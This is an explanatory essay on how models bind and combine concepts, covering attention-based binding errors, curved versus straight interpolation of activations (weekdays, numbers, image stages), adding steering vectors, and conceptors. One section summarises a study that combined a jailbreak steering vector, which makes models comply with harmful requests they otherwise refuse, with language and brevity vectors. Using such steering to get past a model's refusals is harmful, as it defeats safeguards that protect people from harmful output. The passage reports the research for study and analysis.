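If a model represented a picture by simply adding its colour and shape vectors, a red square and a blue circle would have the same representation as a blue square and a red circle. Keeping track of which features belong together is called the binding problem. A vision-language model can partly avoid it because each image patch has its own activation, so "red" and "square" are in one place and "blue" and "circle" are in another. The ambiguity can return when attention combines information from many patches.

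*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* makes the same point with animals: adding a duck vector to a capybara vector can't show which animal is sitting on the other. One remedy it describes is to transform each item by its own matrix before adding. The two pictures then become

A(red + square) + B(blue + circle)

A(blue + square) + B(red + circle)

The sums A·red + B·blue and A·blue + B·red differ by (A − B)(red − blue), which is generally not zero when A and B are different. Each matrix acts as a slot for one object. If a model used such slots, the effect of adding red and blue would depend on which slot each colour was in. A·red + B·blue would describe one red object and one blue object, while A·red + A·blue would assign both colours to the same object, so only the latter is a natural candidate for purple.

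Some evidence suggests that vision-language models do more than add features. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports that they use an object's position in the image as an index to look up its features. Text-only language models add similar markers to the activations of words that belong together.

Even so, overlapping vectors predict mistakes. Savietto and colleagues showed the models up to 40 coloured shapes and asked whether a particular one, such as a purple heart, was present. For each picture, they found the shape whose vector was most similar to the target's and grouped the pictures by that similarity. Accuracy fell as similarity rose, with correlations from −0.90 to −0.97 when the target was present and from −0.69 to −0.88 when it was absent. The models tended to miss hearts that were there and to report purple hearts in pictures that contained only purple stars and blue hearts.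 These correlations are between group averages, so they are less informative about any single picture. Similarity also depends mainly on shared features, so the correlations largely reflect the fact that shapes sharing a feature with the target are distracting.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that a model looks for a green T by comparing each object with the vector green + T, where all the features are perpendicular and have length 1. The target scores 2, a green L or a red T scores 1, and an unrelated object scores 0. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of such scores. Among 40 objects that each share one feature with it, the target receives

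e² / (e² + 40e) = 6 per cent

of the attention, compared with 16 per cent among 40 unrelated objects. Haputhanthri and colleagues did find that attention in Qwen2.5-VL went mainly to the distractors that shared a feature with the target. Training models to write out the coordinates of one object at a time eliminated the binding errors in their tests.

### Two coloured objects in one embedding

Uselis and colleagues found that in CLIP, the sum of two object vectors explained 75 per cent of the variance in embeddings of two-object images, compared with 47 per cent for an untrained encoder. In a plot of scenes with red and blue cubes and spheres, each two-object scene lay close to the line between the points for its two objects shown separately. When the researchers subtracted one object's vector from a scene's embedding and added the vector of a similar object, such as one of a different colour,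 the result closely matched the embedding of the intended scene.

If this also holds for objects that differ only in colour, the average of the embeddings for a red cube and a blue cube is close to the embedding of a scene with both cubes. The average would then represent a joint concept rather than an intermediate one. The study did not test whether such an average is also close to the embedding of a purple cube. The result may not apply to the activations that Savietto and colleagues edited, because each of those represents a small patch of the image, and most patches show only one object.

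## Moving step by step from one concept to a related one

The average of two vectors is one point on the line between them. Some researchers have moved along the whole line in steps and checked the model's output at each one. These experiments show whether the output passes through the concepts in between, and whether equal steps along the line produce equal changes in the output.

### Blending colour words for image generators

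The colour experiments closest to this use image generators. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors called text embeddings. A diffusion model then starts from random noise and, guided by the embeddings, gradually removes it until a picture remains.

Tsai, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Color Me Correctly*, blended the embeddings of two colour words in a prompt for a car:

e = (1 − α)·e_orange + α·e_yellow

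As α rose, the car changed smoothly from orange to yellow. This resembles averaging in CIELAB, where the midpoint between the team's orange, (66, 43, 68), and yellow, (92, −21, 94), is a yellowish orange, (79, 11, 81). The only evidence for the blend itself is one series of pictures. People generally preferred the team's images to those from 11 other methods, but the team's full method also rewrites prompts and adjusts the model's attention, so we can't tell how much blending contributed.

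In *Controllable-Continuous Color Editing in Diffusion Model via Color Mapping*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) used InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. They interpolated between the embeddings of two instructions, such as "color the car light blue" and "color the car dark blue", and recorded the RGB value of one pixel in each edited picture. These values did not change linearly with the interpolation coefficient.

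In one series, a desk was supposed to change from blue to green. It turned too bright a blue at the second step and turned greyish at the third. The CIELAB midpoint between screen blue and screen green is a bluish grey, so the grey desk might mean that the path cut across the middle of the hue circle, though a single series can't establish this.

Yang and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the embedding that would produce a given RGB value, which made the colour changes smoother. Its training embeddings all came from the straight line between two instructions, so the network probably learned mainly which point on that line produces each colour. If so, at least some of the abrupt changes happened because the colours were unevenly spaced along the line.

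Orange and yellow are easy to blend because they are neighbours. A short stretch of a curve is nearly straight, so a blend of neighbouring colours stays close to embeddings that the generator normally receives. There is also no basic colour word between orange and yellow for the blend to skip, whereas a path from red to blue could miss purple.

Tsai and colleagues blend only similar colours. Across the eleven basic colour words, distances between text embeddings only weakly matched distances in every colour space. Within three smaller groups (warm, cool and neutral), the rank correlation with CIELAB averaged 0.924. However, the cool group has just three colours, so its three distances would fall in the right order by chance one time in six. The method puts red in the warm group and blue and purple in the cool group, so it never averages red with blue.

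Blending text embeddings also differs from steering a language model. An image generator can paint a car any shade of yellowish orange, but a language model's output is limited to distinct words. The generator also uses the text embedding as an input throughout denoising, whereas steering edits activations partway through a run. A smooth change in a car's paint is therefore only weak evidence about how a language model's words would change.

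### Weekdays, months, letters and ages

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed interpolation experiments in a language model in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They chose concepts with a known order so that they could tell when the model skipped a value. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and prompted it with simple questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?"

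The team recorded the activation at the last position of each prompt, at layer 28 of 32. They then averaged the activations of all prompts with the same correct answer to get a centroid for that answer. For example, the centroid for Wednesday includes the activations for "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday". The 49 weekday prompts gave seven centroids, each an average of seven activations.

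Next, the team reduced the activations to the 64 dimensions along which they varied most and fitted a curve through the centroids. The curve was a cubic spline, which joins cubic curves smoothly, and it passed exactly through every centroid. The curves for weekdays and months were closed loops, while those for letters and ages were open.

The team also fitted a curve to the model's outputs. For each correct answer, they averaged the probabilities the model gave to the seven days and to all other words combined. When the answer was Wednesday, most of the remaining probability went to neighbouring days, so the outputs also formed a loop in calendar order. Distances along the activation curve closely matched distances along the output curve, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations matched distances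 along the output curve less well, with correlations of 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

The researchers then compared two ways of moving from one value to another:

straight path: π(t) = (1 − t)·h₀ + t·h₁

curved path: π(t) = s((1 − t)·u₀ + t·u₁)

Here h₀ and h₁ are the centroids at the start and end, and t runs from 0 to 1. Their positions along the fitted curve are u₀ and u₁, and s converts a position into a point in activation space. The curved path interpolates between these positions, rather than between the centroids themselves as the straight path does. Halfway between the ages of 20 and 40, for instance, it uses the point on the curve for 30.

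The team placed 50 points along each path. They replaced the model's activation with each point in turn, ran the remaining layers, and averaged the output probabilities over 16 prompts. They did this for all 42 ordered pairs of weekdays and for 50 random pairs in each of the other tasks.

Probability moved through neighbouring values in order along the curved paths, but jumped between non-neighbouring values along the straight ones. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated words was higher than that of any single day, month, letter or age.

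To measure how unusual the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues compared each one with the closest point on the output curve. If p and q are two sets of probabilities, their overlap is

√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + √(p₃q₃) + …

The overlap is 1 if p and q are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The "energy" of an output is the negative logarithm of its overlap with the closest natural output, and the energy of a path is the sum of the energies at its 50 points. A path whose outputs all matched natural ones would have an energy of 0.

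| Concept | Values | Prompts | Energy of straight path | Energy of curved path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 49 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 12 | 84 | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters (C to Z) | 24 | 48 | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages (10 to 100) | 91 | 909 | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The straight paths had 2.6 to 3 times as much energy as the curved ones. However, a path can skip values and still have low energy. "Monday" and "Thursday" are both natural outputs, so a sudden jump between them adds energy only at the few points where the output is changing.

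If the model splits its probability evenly between two distant days, and the closest natural output puts all its probability on one of them, the overlap is √0.5, or 0.71, which gives an energy of 0.35. The total of 0.93 for weekdays is equivalent to fewer than three such points out of 50. The total of 13.49 for ages is equivalent to about 39, so much of a straight path between ages seems to produce outputs that the model would not normally give.

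### From Monday to Thursday

The path from Monday to Thursday shows what a jump implies about the model's geometry. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a flat circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees, then Tuesday is at about 51 degrees, Wednesday at about 103 and Thursday at about 154.

Halfway along the curved path, the activation is at 77 degrees, on the circle between Tuesday and Wednesday. Halfway along the straight path, it points in the same direction but is only 0.22 from the centre. The table shows at how many of the 50 points each day would be the closest in direction.

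| Path | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved | 8 | 17 | 17 | 8 |
| Straight | 18 | 7 | 7 | 18 |

On a flat circle, the straight path from Monday to Thursday would still pass through Tuesday and Wednesday, only faster. So if the model jumps directly to Thursday, the days probably don't lie on a flat circle.

One possibility is that each day's centroid also has a part of its own, as in the earlier calculation for colours. If the circle accounts for a share q of each centroid's squared length (measured from the centre), the average of Monday and Thursday is closer to Tuesday or Wednesday than to its own endpoints only if

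0.40q > 1 − 0.90q

This requires q to be more than about 77 per cent. Below that, the halfway point is closest to Monday and Thursday. These calculations use assumed geometries, not measurements of Llama.

The experiment is more relevant to the average of red and blue than to their sum, because the halfway point of a straight path is the average of two raw centroids. It also replaces activations instead of adding to them, which removes information about the context. That loss matters little in the weekday prompts, where only the answer counts, but it would matter more in ordinary text.

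Wurgaft and colleagues tested some two-dimensional concepts, but not colours, which differ from weekdays in having several dimensions. They assigned arbitrary nouns to positions on a grid or on the surface of a cylinder, which has one dimension that loops and one that doesn't, much like hue and lightness. They then generated prompts by moving at random between neighbouring positions. After 2,048 nouns, the model's activations reflected the layout. By following a fitted surface, the team could change a noun's position along one dimension with little effect on the other, while straight paths again produced jumps.

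The team found a similar problem in a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Halfway along a straight path between two positions, the predicted frame showed a blurred or ambiguously placed car. When the path followed the curve instead, the car moved smoothly up the hill. An average can therefore fail to represent the state in between, even when the output is a picture that can show any position.

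### How much of the smoothness is built in

The comparison with straight paths gives the curve an advantage, because the curve passes through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday. The model unsurprisingly answers "Tuesday" when researchers replace an activation with Tuesday's centroid. Any path through these centroids in calendar order would probably produce the days in that order.

The way the path was constructed guarantees only part of the result. Between Tuesday and Wednesday, the probability mostly shifted from one day to the other, although unrelated words could have dominated the outputs. The finding would be stronger if the path had reached both days without using their centroids.

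The two methods also differed in that the straight one replaced the whole activation, while the curved one changed only the 64 chosen dimensions and kept the rest from the prompt. This shouldn't matter for weekdays or letters, because their 49 and 48 prompts can differ from one another in at most 48 and 47 dimensions, so the 64 dimensions can contain all of the differences. It could matter for ages, which had 909 prompts, but the curve's advantage was no larger there than in the other tasks. This difference between the methods is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

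Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose 20 points along the curve of natural outputs, such as those leading from Monday to Thursday, and searched for activations that would make the model produce them. They started with the straight line between the endpoint centroids and repeatedly adjusted the path to bring the model's outputs closer to the targets. They then measured how closely the resulting path followed the activation curve, using R², where 1 is a perfect match.

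| Concept | Path found by the search | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

This partly answers the objection, because the search moved the path away from the straight line and towards the curve without using the activation centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday. The activations that produce "Tuesday" therefore tend to lie near those the model normally has when the answer is Tuesday. This was not guaranteed, since very different activations could in principle lead to the same output.

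But the target outputs also came from a spline, which passed exactly through the natural outputs for Tuesday and Wednesday. The search was for activations that would produce these days in order, so it can't show that a path from Monday to Thursday would pass through them without that target. It was also limited to 32 of the dimensions along which natural activations vary most, which made the curve easier to find. For ages, the match was only moderate even with this restriction.

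A more direct test would be to fit the curve without Wednesday and check whether steering along it still made the model write "Wednesday". The same problem would arise with colour. If researchers fitted a curve through the centroids for red, purple and blue, steering along it would probably make a model write "purple". That would show that purple's own activation produces the word, but it wouldn't show that red and blue combine to make purple.

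### Halfway between 300 and 700

Numbers offer a cleaner test because the intermediate value is known exactly. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the distribution. If the list had a mean of 300 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 100, so did the model's predictions. Several of the researchers also worked on the weekday study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

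The team collected activations for means from 300 to 700, with the spread fixed at 100. Their centroids formed a curve. To move the model from a mean of 300 to one of 500, the researchers added half the difference between the endpoint centroids:

h′ = h + ½(μ₇₀₀ − μ₃₀₀)

Unlike the weekday experiment, this is ordinary additive steering. It moved the predictions towards 500 but spread them too widely. When the team followed the curve instead, the predictions stayed close to a normal distribution with a spread of 100.

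This result is informative because the team steered at the last layer. Averaging two activations near the output gives roughly the geometric mean of their probabilities; that is, it averages their logarithms. For two perfect normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and a spread of 100, this would give a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same spread, so the straight path should have worked.

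A likely explanation is that the model's probabilities for distant numbers don't fall as fast as those of a true normal distribution. The table gives the logarithm of each number's probability relative to that of the most likely number. The last column is calculated as if this logarithm never fell below −4.

| Number | List with mean 300 | List with mean 700 | Average | Average with a floor of −4 |
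|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | −8 | −4 | −2 |
| 500 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 700 | −8 | 0 | −4 | −2 |

With true normal distributions, 500 is the most likely of the three numbers at the halfway point. With the floor, 300, 500 and 700 are equally likely, so the distribution is much too wide. The floor is an illustrative assumption, and the calculation ignores the model's final rescaling step. The calculation still shows that the result depends on how unlikely each endpoint is under the other's distribution. Similarly, averaging red and blue activations near the output would favour "purple" only if each activation made the other colour's name unlikely enough.

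A wide distribution may be a natural state for the model, since it becomes highly uncertain on its own when the evidence changes. In another experiment, the team gave it 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300 and then switched to a mean of 700. The mean of its predictions adjusted quickly, but their spread increased and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. If colours behaved the same way, the average of red and blue might represent uncertainty about which colour applies. The model would then output sometimes "red" and sometimes "blue", rather than "purple".

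The study also supports the idea that neighbouring values are easier to combine. The researchers trained linear probes to recognise means from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. They could estimate the probe for 350 by interpolating between those for 300 and 400. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 was less accurate on pairs of means further along the range.

Changing two properties at once was less successful. Sarfati and colleagues added the shift for a new mean to the shift for a new spread, but the result did not match the centroid for lists with both changes. A mean and a spread can apply to the same list, as a colour and a shape can apply to the same object, so even compatible properties don't always combine by addition.

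### Curved steering in image generators

Weekdays are an imperfect model for colour because nothing lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, whereas visual properties often have intermediate states. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, studied ten such properties in FLUX.1, a family of image generators. For each one, they wrote prompts for five ordered stages. Hair, for example, went from straight through slightly wavy, wavy and curly to coily. The other concepts included human age, weather, phases of the moon and the development of a butterfly, but no colours.

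The team generated all five stages from the same initial noise, so that differences in the activations came mainly from the prompt. They measured how much of the change from the first stage to each intermediate stage was perpendicular to the line joining the first stage to the last. A score of 0 means the change follows the line exactly, and 1 means it is entirely perpendicular. Every intermediate stage scored above 0.4, and most scored above 0.7.

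The paper interprets a score of 0.7 as meaning that at most 30 per cent of the change lies along the line. If the scale compares lengths, as its description suggests, the figure should be about 71 per cent, because the parts of the change along the line and perpendicular to it are the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. A score of 0.7 still puts the change at an angle of about 44 degrees to the line, so the intermediate stages are clearly off it.

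To follow the bend, the researchers trained a small network that assigns each activation a position z along a curve γ. They then added the vector

v = γ(z + α) − γ(z)

If γ is a straight line, v is the same everywhere and the method is ordinary steering. Otherwise, v depends on how far along γ the image already is. The method adds v to the image's activation, so it keeps the rest of that activation.

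With ordinary steering, images tended to stay at the first stage and then jump to the last, from straight hair to curly or from a young face to an elderly one. With curved steering, the hair became wavy first and the face passed through middle age. The jumps occurred even though a picture can show any degree of curliness, so the need to choose between separate words can't fully explain the jumps in language models.

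Butt and colleagues also tested whether the smoothness was built in, by fitting the curve to only the first three stages and then steering through all five. The table shows average results for the FLUX.1-schnell model. The first measure is how well the image changed in the direction the prompts described (higher is better). The second is how much the steered images differed as a group from images generated directly from the prompts (lower is better).

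| Stages used for fitting | Steering | Change in the right direction | Difference from prompted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Straight | 0.108 | 47.9 |
| All five | Curved | 0.170 | 28.6 |
| First three | Straight | 0.050 | 89.1 |
| First three | Curved | 0.110 | 61.7 |

Extending a curve fitted to straight, slightly wavy and wavy hair produced curly and coily hair, while steering along a straight line produced visible errors. This is better evidence of a real curved structure than a curve that passes through the centroids it was fitted to. The curly and coily stages still had some influence on the result, because the team chose the steering strength for each stage by comparing the images with that stage's prompt. Curved steering also did much worse with three stages than with five.

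The withheld stages lay beyond the end of the fitted curve, so the network had to continue the trend past wavy hair. Purple lies between red and blue, so leaving it out would instead test whether a curve fitted to the remaining hues passes near the model's own activation for purple.

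## Adding two concept vectors at once

Moving along a line from one concept's vector to another's weakens the first concept as it strengthens the second. Adding both vectors at full strength avoids this trade-off. Researchers have tried this with languages, personality traits and writing styles. Most of these can apply to the same text at once, so they may be easier to combine than red and blue.

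### Early mixing experiments

In an informal 2023 experiment, a researcher mixed the activations of two whole inputs in FLAN-T5, a model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. One version of the model described how a person would feel in a given situation. The researcher ran it on one situation, multiplied the activations after one encoder block by a constant, and added the result to the activations for a second situation at the same block.

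Adding the vectors for winning a poetry competition and breaking a leg, with a multiplier of 1, gave pain, surprise and "a sense of triumph for overcoming a challenging physical and mental challenge". With a multiplier of 1.5 on the broken-leg vector, the triumph disappeared.

In another version, the output was a list of ingredients. Mixing tacos with chicken pie gave a list with both chicken and tortillas. Mixing a ham sandwich with a cheese sandwich gave neither ham nor cheese, only the bread, salad, condiments and seasoning that both recipes share. The sandwiches are the closer parallel to red and blue, and mixing them gave a generic sandwich, though one pair can't establish a pattern. Adding whole activations doubles whatever the inputs have in common, just as adding uncentred colour vectors gives mostly "colour".

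The follow-up, *Activation adding experiments with llama-7b*, used a model without a separate encoder and added only the attention values from the second text. Mixing "Economic progress" into a text about climate change at layer 20 of 32 produced a sentence that called climate change both a threat to food security and an opportunity for agriculture. Mixing "Baguettes, Cheese, Croissants" into a sentence about Germany at layer 25, with a multiplier of 17, replaced Berlin with Paris: "The capital of Germany is Paris, but the capital of France is Paris."

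The researcher used trial and error, and later an automated search, to find layers that worked, but gave examples without success rates. Reading the outputs is a weak test of whether two concepts combined, because FLAN-T5 described even the broken leg on its own as "a combination" of feelings.

### A language and a behaviour

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues published a more systematic study, *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, in September 2026. They combined vectors for the language of the answer, for brevity and for jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with harmful requests). They used Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion.

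Each vector was a difference of means, scaled to length 1. The team tested each attribute's vector alone to choose its layer and strength, then added each vector at its own layer. In Llama 8B, for example, the language vector was added at layer 6 and the other two at layer 14. The team scored the answers on each intended attribute and on relevance, then combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if any score is low (0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18).

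All three vectors worked alone at suitable layers and strengths. The table compares the combinations with written instructions asking for the same attributes.

| Attributes combined | Steering compared with instructions |
|---|---|
| Language and jailbreaking | Better on average in all four models |
| Language and brevity | Generally worse on average |
| All three | Better in all four models |

Kang and colleagues conclude that combining vectors can work if each is added at the right layer. But comparing steering with instructions is a poor way to measure how well vectors combine, because models often refused harmful requests despite the instructions, which made the instructions easier to beat. Steering did better than instructions in the two combinations that included jailbreaking and worse in the one that didn't, so the difference may reflect the instructions' weakness more than the vectors'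 compatibility.

Text with a high score can also be badly written. One of the team's examples of successful steering is a brief German answer about vaccines that is on topic but has several grammatical errors.

### How often two traits survive together

*PERSONA* (2026), which presents a method for controlling a model's personality, reports that the vectors for inventive and nervous kept nearly all of their effect when added together. Steering with the inventive vector alone raised the model's inventive score from 63.3 to 88.4, and steering with the nervous vector alone raised its nervous score from 13.0 to 45.6. With the sum of the two vectors, the scores were 87.9 and 44.8, so each trait kept about 98 per cent of its gain. The two traits belong to different dimensions of personality (openness and neuroticism), and a person can easily be both inventive and nervous.

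Results vary much more across a full set of pairs. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits, including humorous, sarcastic, optimistic and sombre, in Qwen3-8B. They added both vectors at layer 20 at the highest strength they had used for single traits. Another language model then rated each trait from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Rule | Pairs |
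|---|---|---|
| Constructive | Both traits score at least 50, and neither falls by more than 20 points from its score alone | 64 (37%) |
| Dominant | One trait scores at least 50, and the other falls by more than 20 | 67 (39%) |
| Destructive | Both traits fall by more than 20 | 40 (23%) |

The rules for the dominant and destructive outcomes overlap. If two traits both fall from 90 to 60, the pair counts as both, although each trait is still fairly strong. The number of pairs assigned to each outcome therefore depends partly on which rule takes precedence.

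Three of the traits were defaults, meaning the model already expressed them strongly without steering. No pair that included a default was destructive, so all 40 destructive pairs came from the 120 pairs of non-default traits, a rate of one in three. This is not very surprising, because the model expresses a default trait even without its vector.

Both vectors were added at full strength, so some of the 40 failures could be due to steering too hard rather than to a conflict between the traits. Each trait was also rated separately, so a constructive result for humorous and sombre could mean a joke followed by a lament rather than a blend, such as dark humour throughout.

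More vectors make matters worse. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, combined up to four style vectors, such as informal tone and hyperbole, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tried four methods:

- removing the overlap between the vectors and adding what was left
- adding each vector at a different layer
- averaging the vectors, each multiplied by its own tuned strength
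- scaling the vectors to the same length before averaging them

The styles became significantly weaker with every method as the number of vectors grew. Averaging itself partly explains this for two of the methods, since averaging four vectors leaves each at a quarter of its strength unless the researcher raises the overall strength. But the styles also weakened with the method that uses separate layers, which resembles the one Kang and colleagues used, so choosing a layer for each vector doesn't reliably prevent the loss. Subbiah and colleagues had picked styles that complement each other, so contradictory goals are a less likely cause.

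### What the angle between vectors predicts

These failures may occur because vectors interfere with each other unless they are perpendicular. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that adding two perpendicular trait vectors can make a model express both traits without an unusually large strength for either vector.

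Suppose a model detects each concept by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's vector, and that all the vectors have length 1 and the same cosine similarity c to each other. Adding the red and blue vectors to the activation then raises the dot products for red and blue by 1 + c each, and the dot product for a third concept, such as purple, by 2c.

| Cosine similarity | Red and blue detectors | Detector for a third concept |
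|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.79 | 1.79 | 1.58 |

Adding two opposed vectors weakens both concepts because the vectors partly cancel. Adding two similar vectors strengthens both concepts but also activates the detectors for related concepts. When red and blue are added together, their detectors read higher than the third concept's by 1 − c, where c is the similarity between the vectors. Red has the same margin when added alone. This margin shrinks as the vectors become more similar.

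Kang and colleagues found that their language, jailbreak and brevity vectors were nearly perpendicular to one another. This fits the theory, but unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The exception was that the language and brevity vectors had a slight positive similarity in late layers. The team suggests this as a reason the pair combined less reliably, but they added the vectors at earlier layers than those where the similarity appeared. The similarity was also stronger for languages whose text splits into more tokens, so it may partly reflect text length.

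Results for individual languages provide more support. In Qwen 32B, adding the jailbreak vector reduced the success of language steering only for German and Russian, the two target languages whose vectors were most similar to it in late layers. Two languages picked at random from the nine targets would be the two most similar ones one time in 36. But this is one example from four models and two pairings, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

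The languages in the study are themselves a family of related concepts. Vectors for different languages had cosine similarities of roughly 0.6 to 1.0 in early layers. Some of this similarity comes from the method, which subtracts the same English centroid to get every language vector. If the centroids for English, German and French were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the German and French vectors would have a similarity of 0.5. The study didn't combine two language vectors, which would have been the closest parallel to adding red and blue.

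### Conceptors: regions instead of directions

A single vector can't record how widely a concept's activations spread. A conceptor does this with a matrix, which represents the region they occupy as an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) centred on the origin. If R is the average of xxᵀ over a concept's activations x, and I is the identity matrix, the conceptor is

C = R(R + I/a²)⁻¹

The aperture a controls how much of an activation the matrix keeps. If the concept's activations have an average squared size of σ along a main axis of the ellipsoid, the conceptor keeps a fraction σ/(σ + 1/a²) of the component along that axis. This fraction is close to 1 in directions where the concept's activations are large and close to 0 where they are small. To steer, researchers replace h with βCh, where β sets the strength.

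Conceptors have their own versions of the logical operations:

- NOT A = I − A
- A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹
- A OR B = NOT (NOT A AND NOT B)

Suppose that red activations lie mainly along one axis and blue activations along another, perpendicular one. The table shows how much each conceptor keeps.

| Axis | Red | Blue | Red AND blue | Red OR blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red's own | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
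| Blue's own | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The sum of the red and blue vectors is (1, 1), which contains both colours in full. AND removes nearly all of both, because neither axis is important to both concepts. OR is closer to the sum. If the colours also share a third axis for "colour in general", on which both score 0.9, AND keeps 0.82 of that axis. AND would then push a model towards colour in general, and would favour purple only if purple's activations lie in the region that red and blue share.

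Unlike adding a vector, multiplying by a conceptor can only scale what the activation already contains. If h has no component along the red axis, no value of β will create one.

An ellipsoid centred on the origin also extends equally far in a direction and its opposite. When two equally long, thin ellipsoids along r and b are combined through AND or OR, the result is longest along r + b if the cosine similarity of r and b is positive, and along r − b if negative. On a flat hue circle, centred red and blue have a similarity of −0.5, and r − b points to orange. Combining conceptors could therefore fail to produce magenta on this circle, even though adding the vectors does. A large enough shared component would make the similarity positive and avoid the problem.

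### Conceptors compared with addition

*Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (Postmus and Abreu, 2024) compares the two approaches on simple word tasks in GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters. The table gives the best accuracy for four of the tasks.

| Task | Added vector | Added vector, centred | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% |
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% |
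| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% |
| Present to past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% |

They then tested three composite tasks, such as giving the French for a word's antonym. Steering with the AND of two conceptors was more accurate than steering with the average of two vectors. For French antonyms, it even beat a single vector computed from examples of the composite task.

This is evidence that a model can carry out two operations at once when researchers combine their representations. It's weaker evidence for AND as a way of combining them, since conceptors were already much more accurate on the individual tasks. The composite tasks are also joint concepts, because a single answer can be both French and an antonym.

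*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the effect of AND depends on how closely the concepts are related. The researchers measured the overlap between the ten main directions of each concept, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. The overlap was 0.19 between political leaning and sentiment, and 0.50 between attitudes to abortion and attitudes to LGBTQ rights. They then gave Gemma-2-2B 300 multiple-choice questions for each pair. Each question had one answer related to both concepts, one related only to the first, one related only to the second, and one neutral answer.

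| Pair | Overlap | Probability of "both", unsteered | With AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and sentiment | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Abortion and LGBTQ rights | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues argue that AND is more meaningful when concepts overlap. The probabilities barely support this, because the probability of the answer related to both concepts rose by 0.06 for the unrelated pair and 0.05 for the related pair. For politics and sentiment, however, the model did not pick that answer more often, even though its probability rose.

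Suppressing one of two related concepts had a clearer effect. With "abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights", the probability of the answer about abortion alone rose from 0.20 to 0.27, and the probability of the answer about LGBTQ rights alone fell from 0.31 to 0.22.

The experiment did not compare AND with summed vectors. For single concepts, adding a raw mean activation produced degenerate text in 58 per cent of settings, or 30 per cent when the team first subtracted a neutral average. Conceptors produced degenerate text in only 13 per cent of settings when the team mixed their output with the original activation, but in 38 per cent when the output replaced it.

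### Arithmetic inside a concept subspace

Another approach removes irrelevant information from the activations before adding them. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing in Llama-2-7b. The activation for "Athens" also encodes its spelling and other details unrelated to countries.

To isolate meaning, the team used attention heads that copy the meanings of earlier words. They summed the matrices that determine what 80 of these heads write to the residual stream and multiplied each activation by the sum. They then computed the analogy and checked whether the nearest word in the dataset was correct.

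For capital cities, accuracy rose from 47 per cent with raw activations to 80 per cent with transformed ones. Similar heads that copy exact tokens helped with spelling analogies such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Feucht and colleagues report about 80 per cent accuracy with these heads, compared with about 30 per cent for raw activations. Reducing the transformation from the model's 4,096 dimensions to 256 didn't lower accuracy.

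*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) found evidence in six models that, within suitable subspaces, a weighted sum of the activations for the question word and the separator after it could approximate the activation for the answer. The fit was poor in early layers and improved in later ones.

In the earlier calculation, the sum of red and blue was closest to purple only if a hue circle accounted for more than two thirds of each colour vector. A transformation that removed spelling and other irrelevant details could raise that share, so the sum might be closest to purple in a colour subspace even if it isn't in the raw activations.

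Analogies are an easier test than mixing because subtracting Greece removes the unwanted country, and adding blue to red has no such step. Even so, when the arithmetic failed on tasks such as verb endings, the nearest word was often one from the original expression, which is the same kind of failure as red plus blue staying closest to red. The study measured distances between activations, so it doesn't show what the model would write if steered with the resulting vectors.

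### Emotions as a second family

As with colours, psychologists have measured how emotions relate to each other without using language models. They usually describe these relations with two dimensions: valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense it is). Unlike a surface, which has one colour at a time, a person can feel two emotions at once, and English has words such as "bittersweet" for some combinations.

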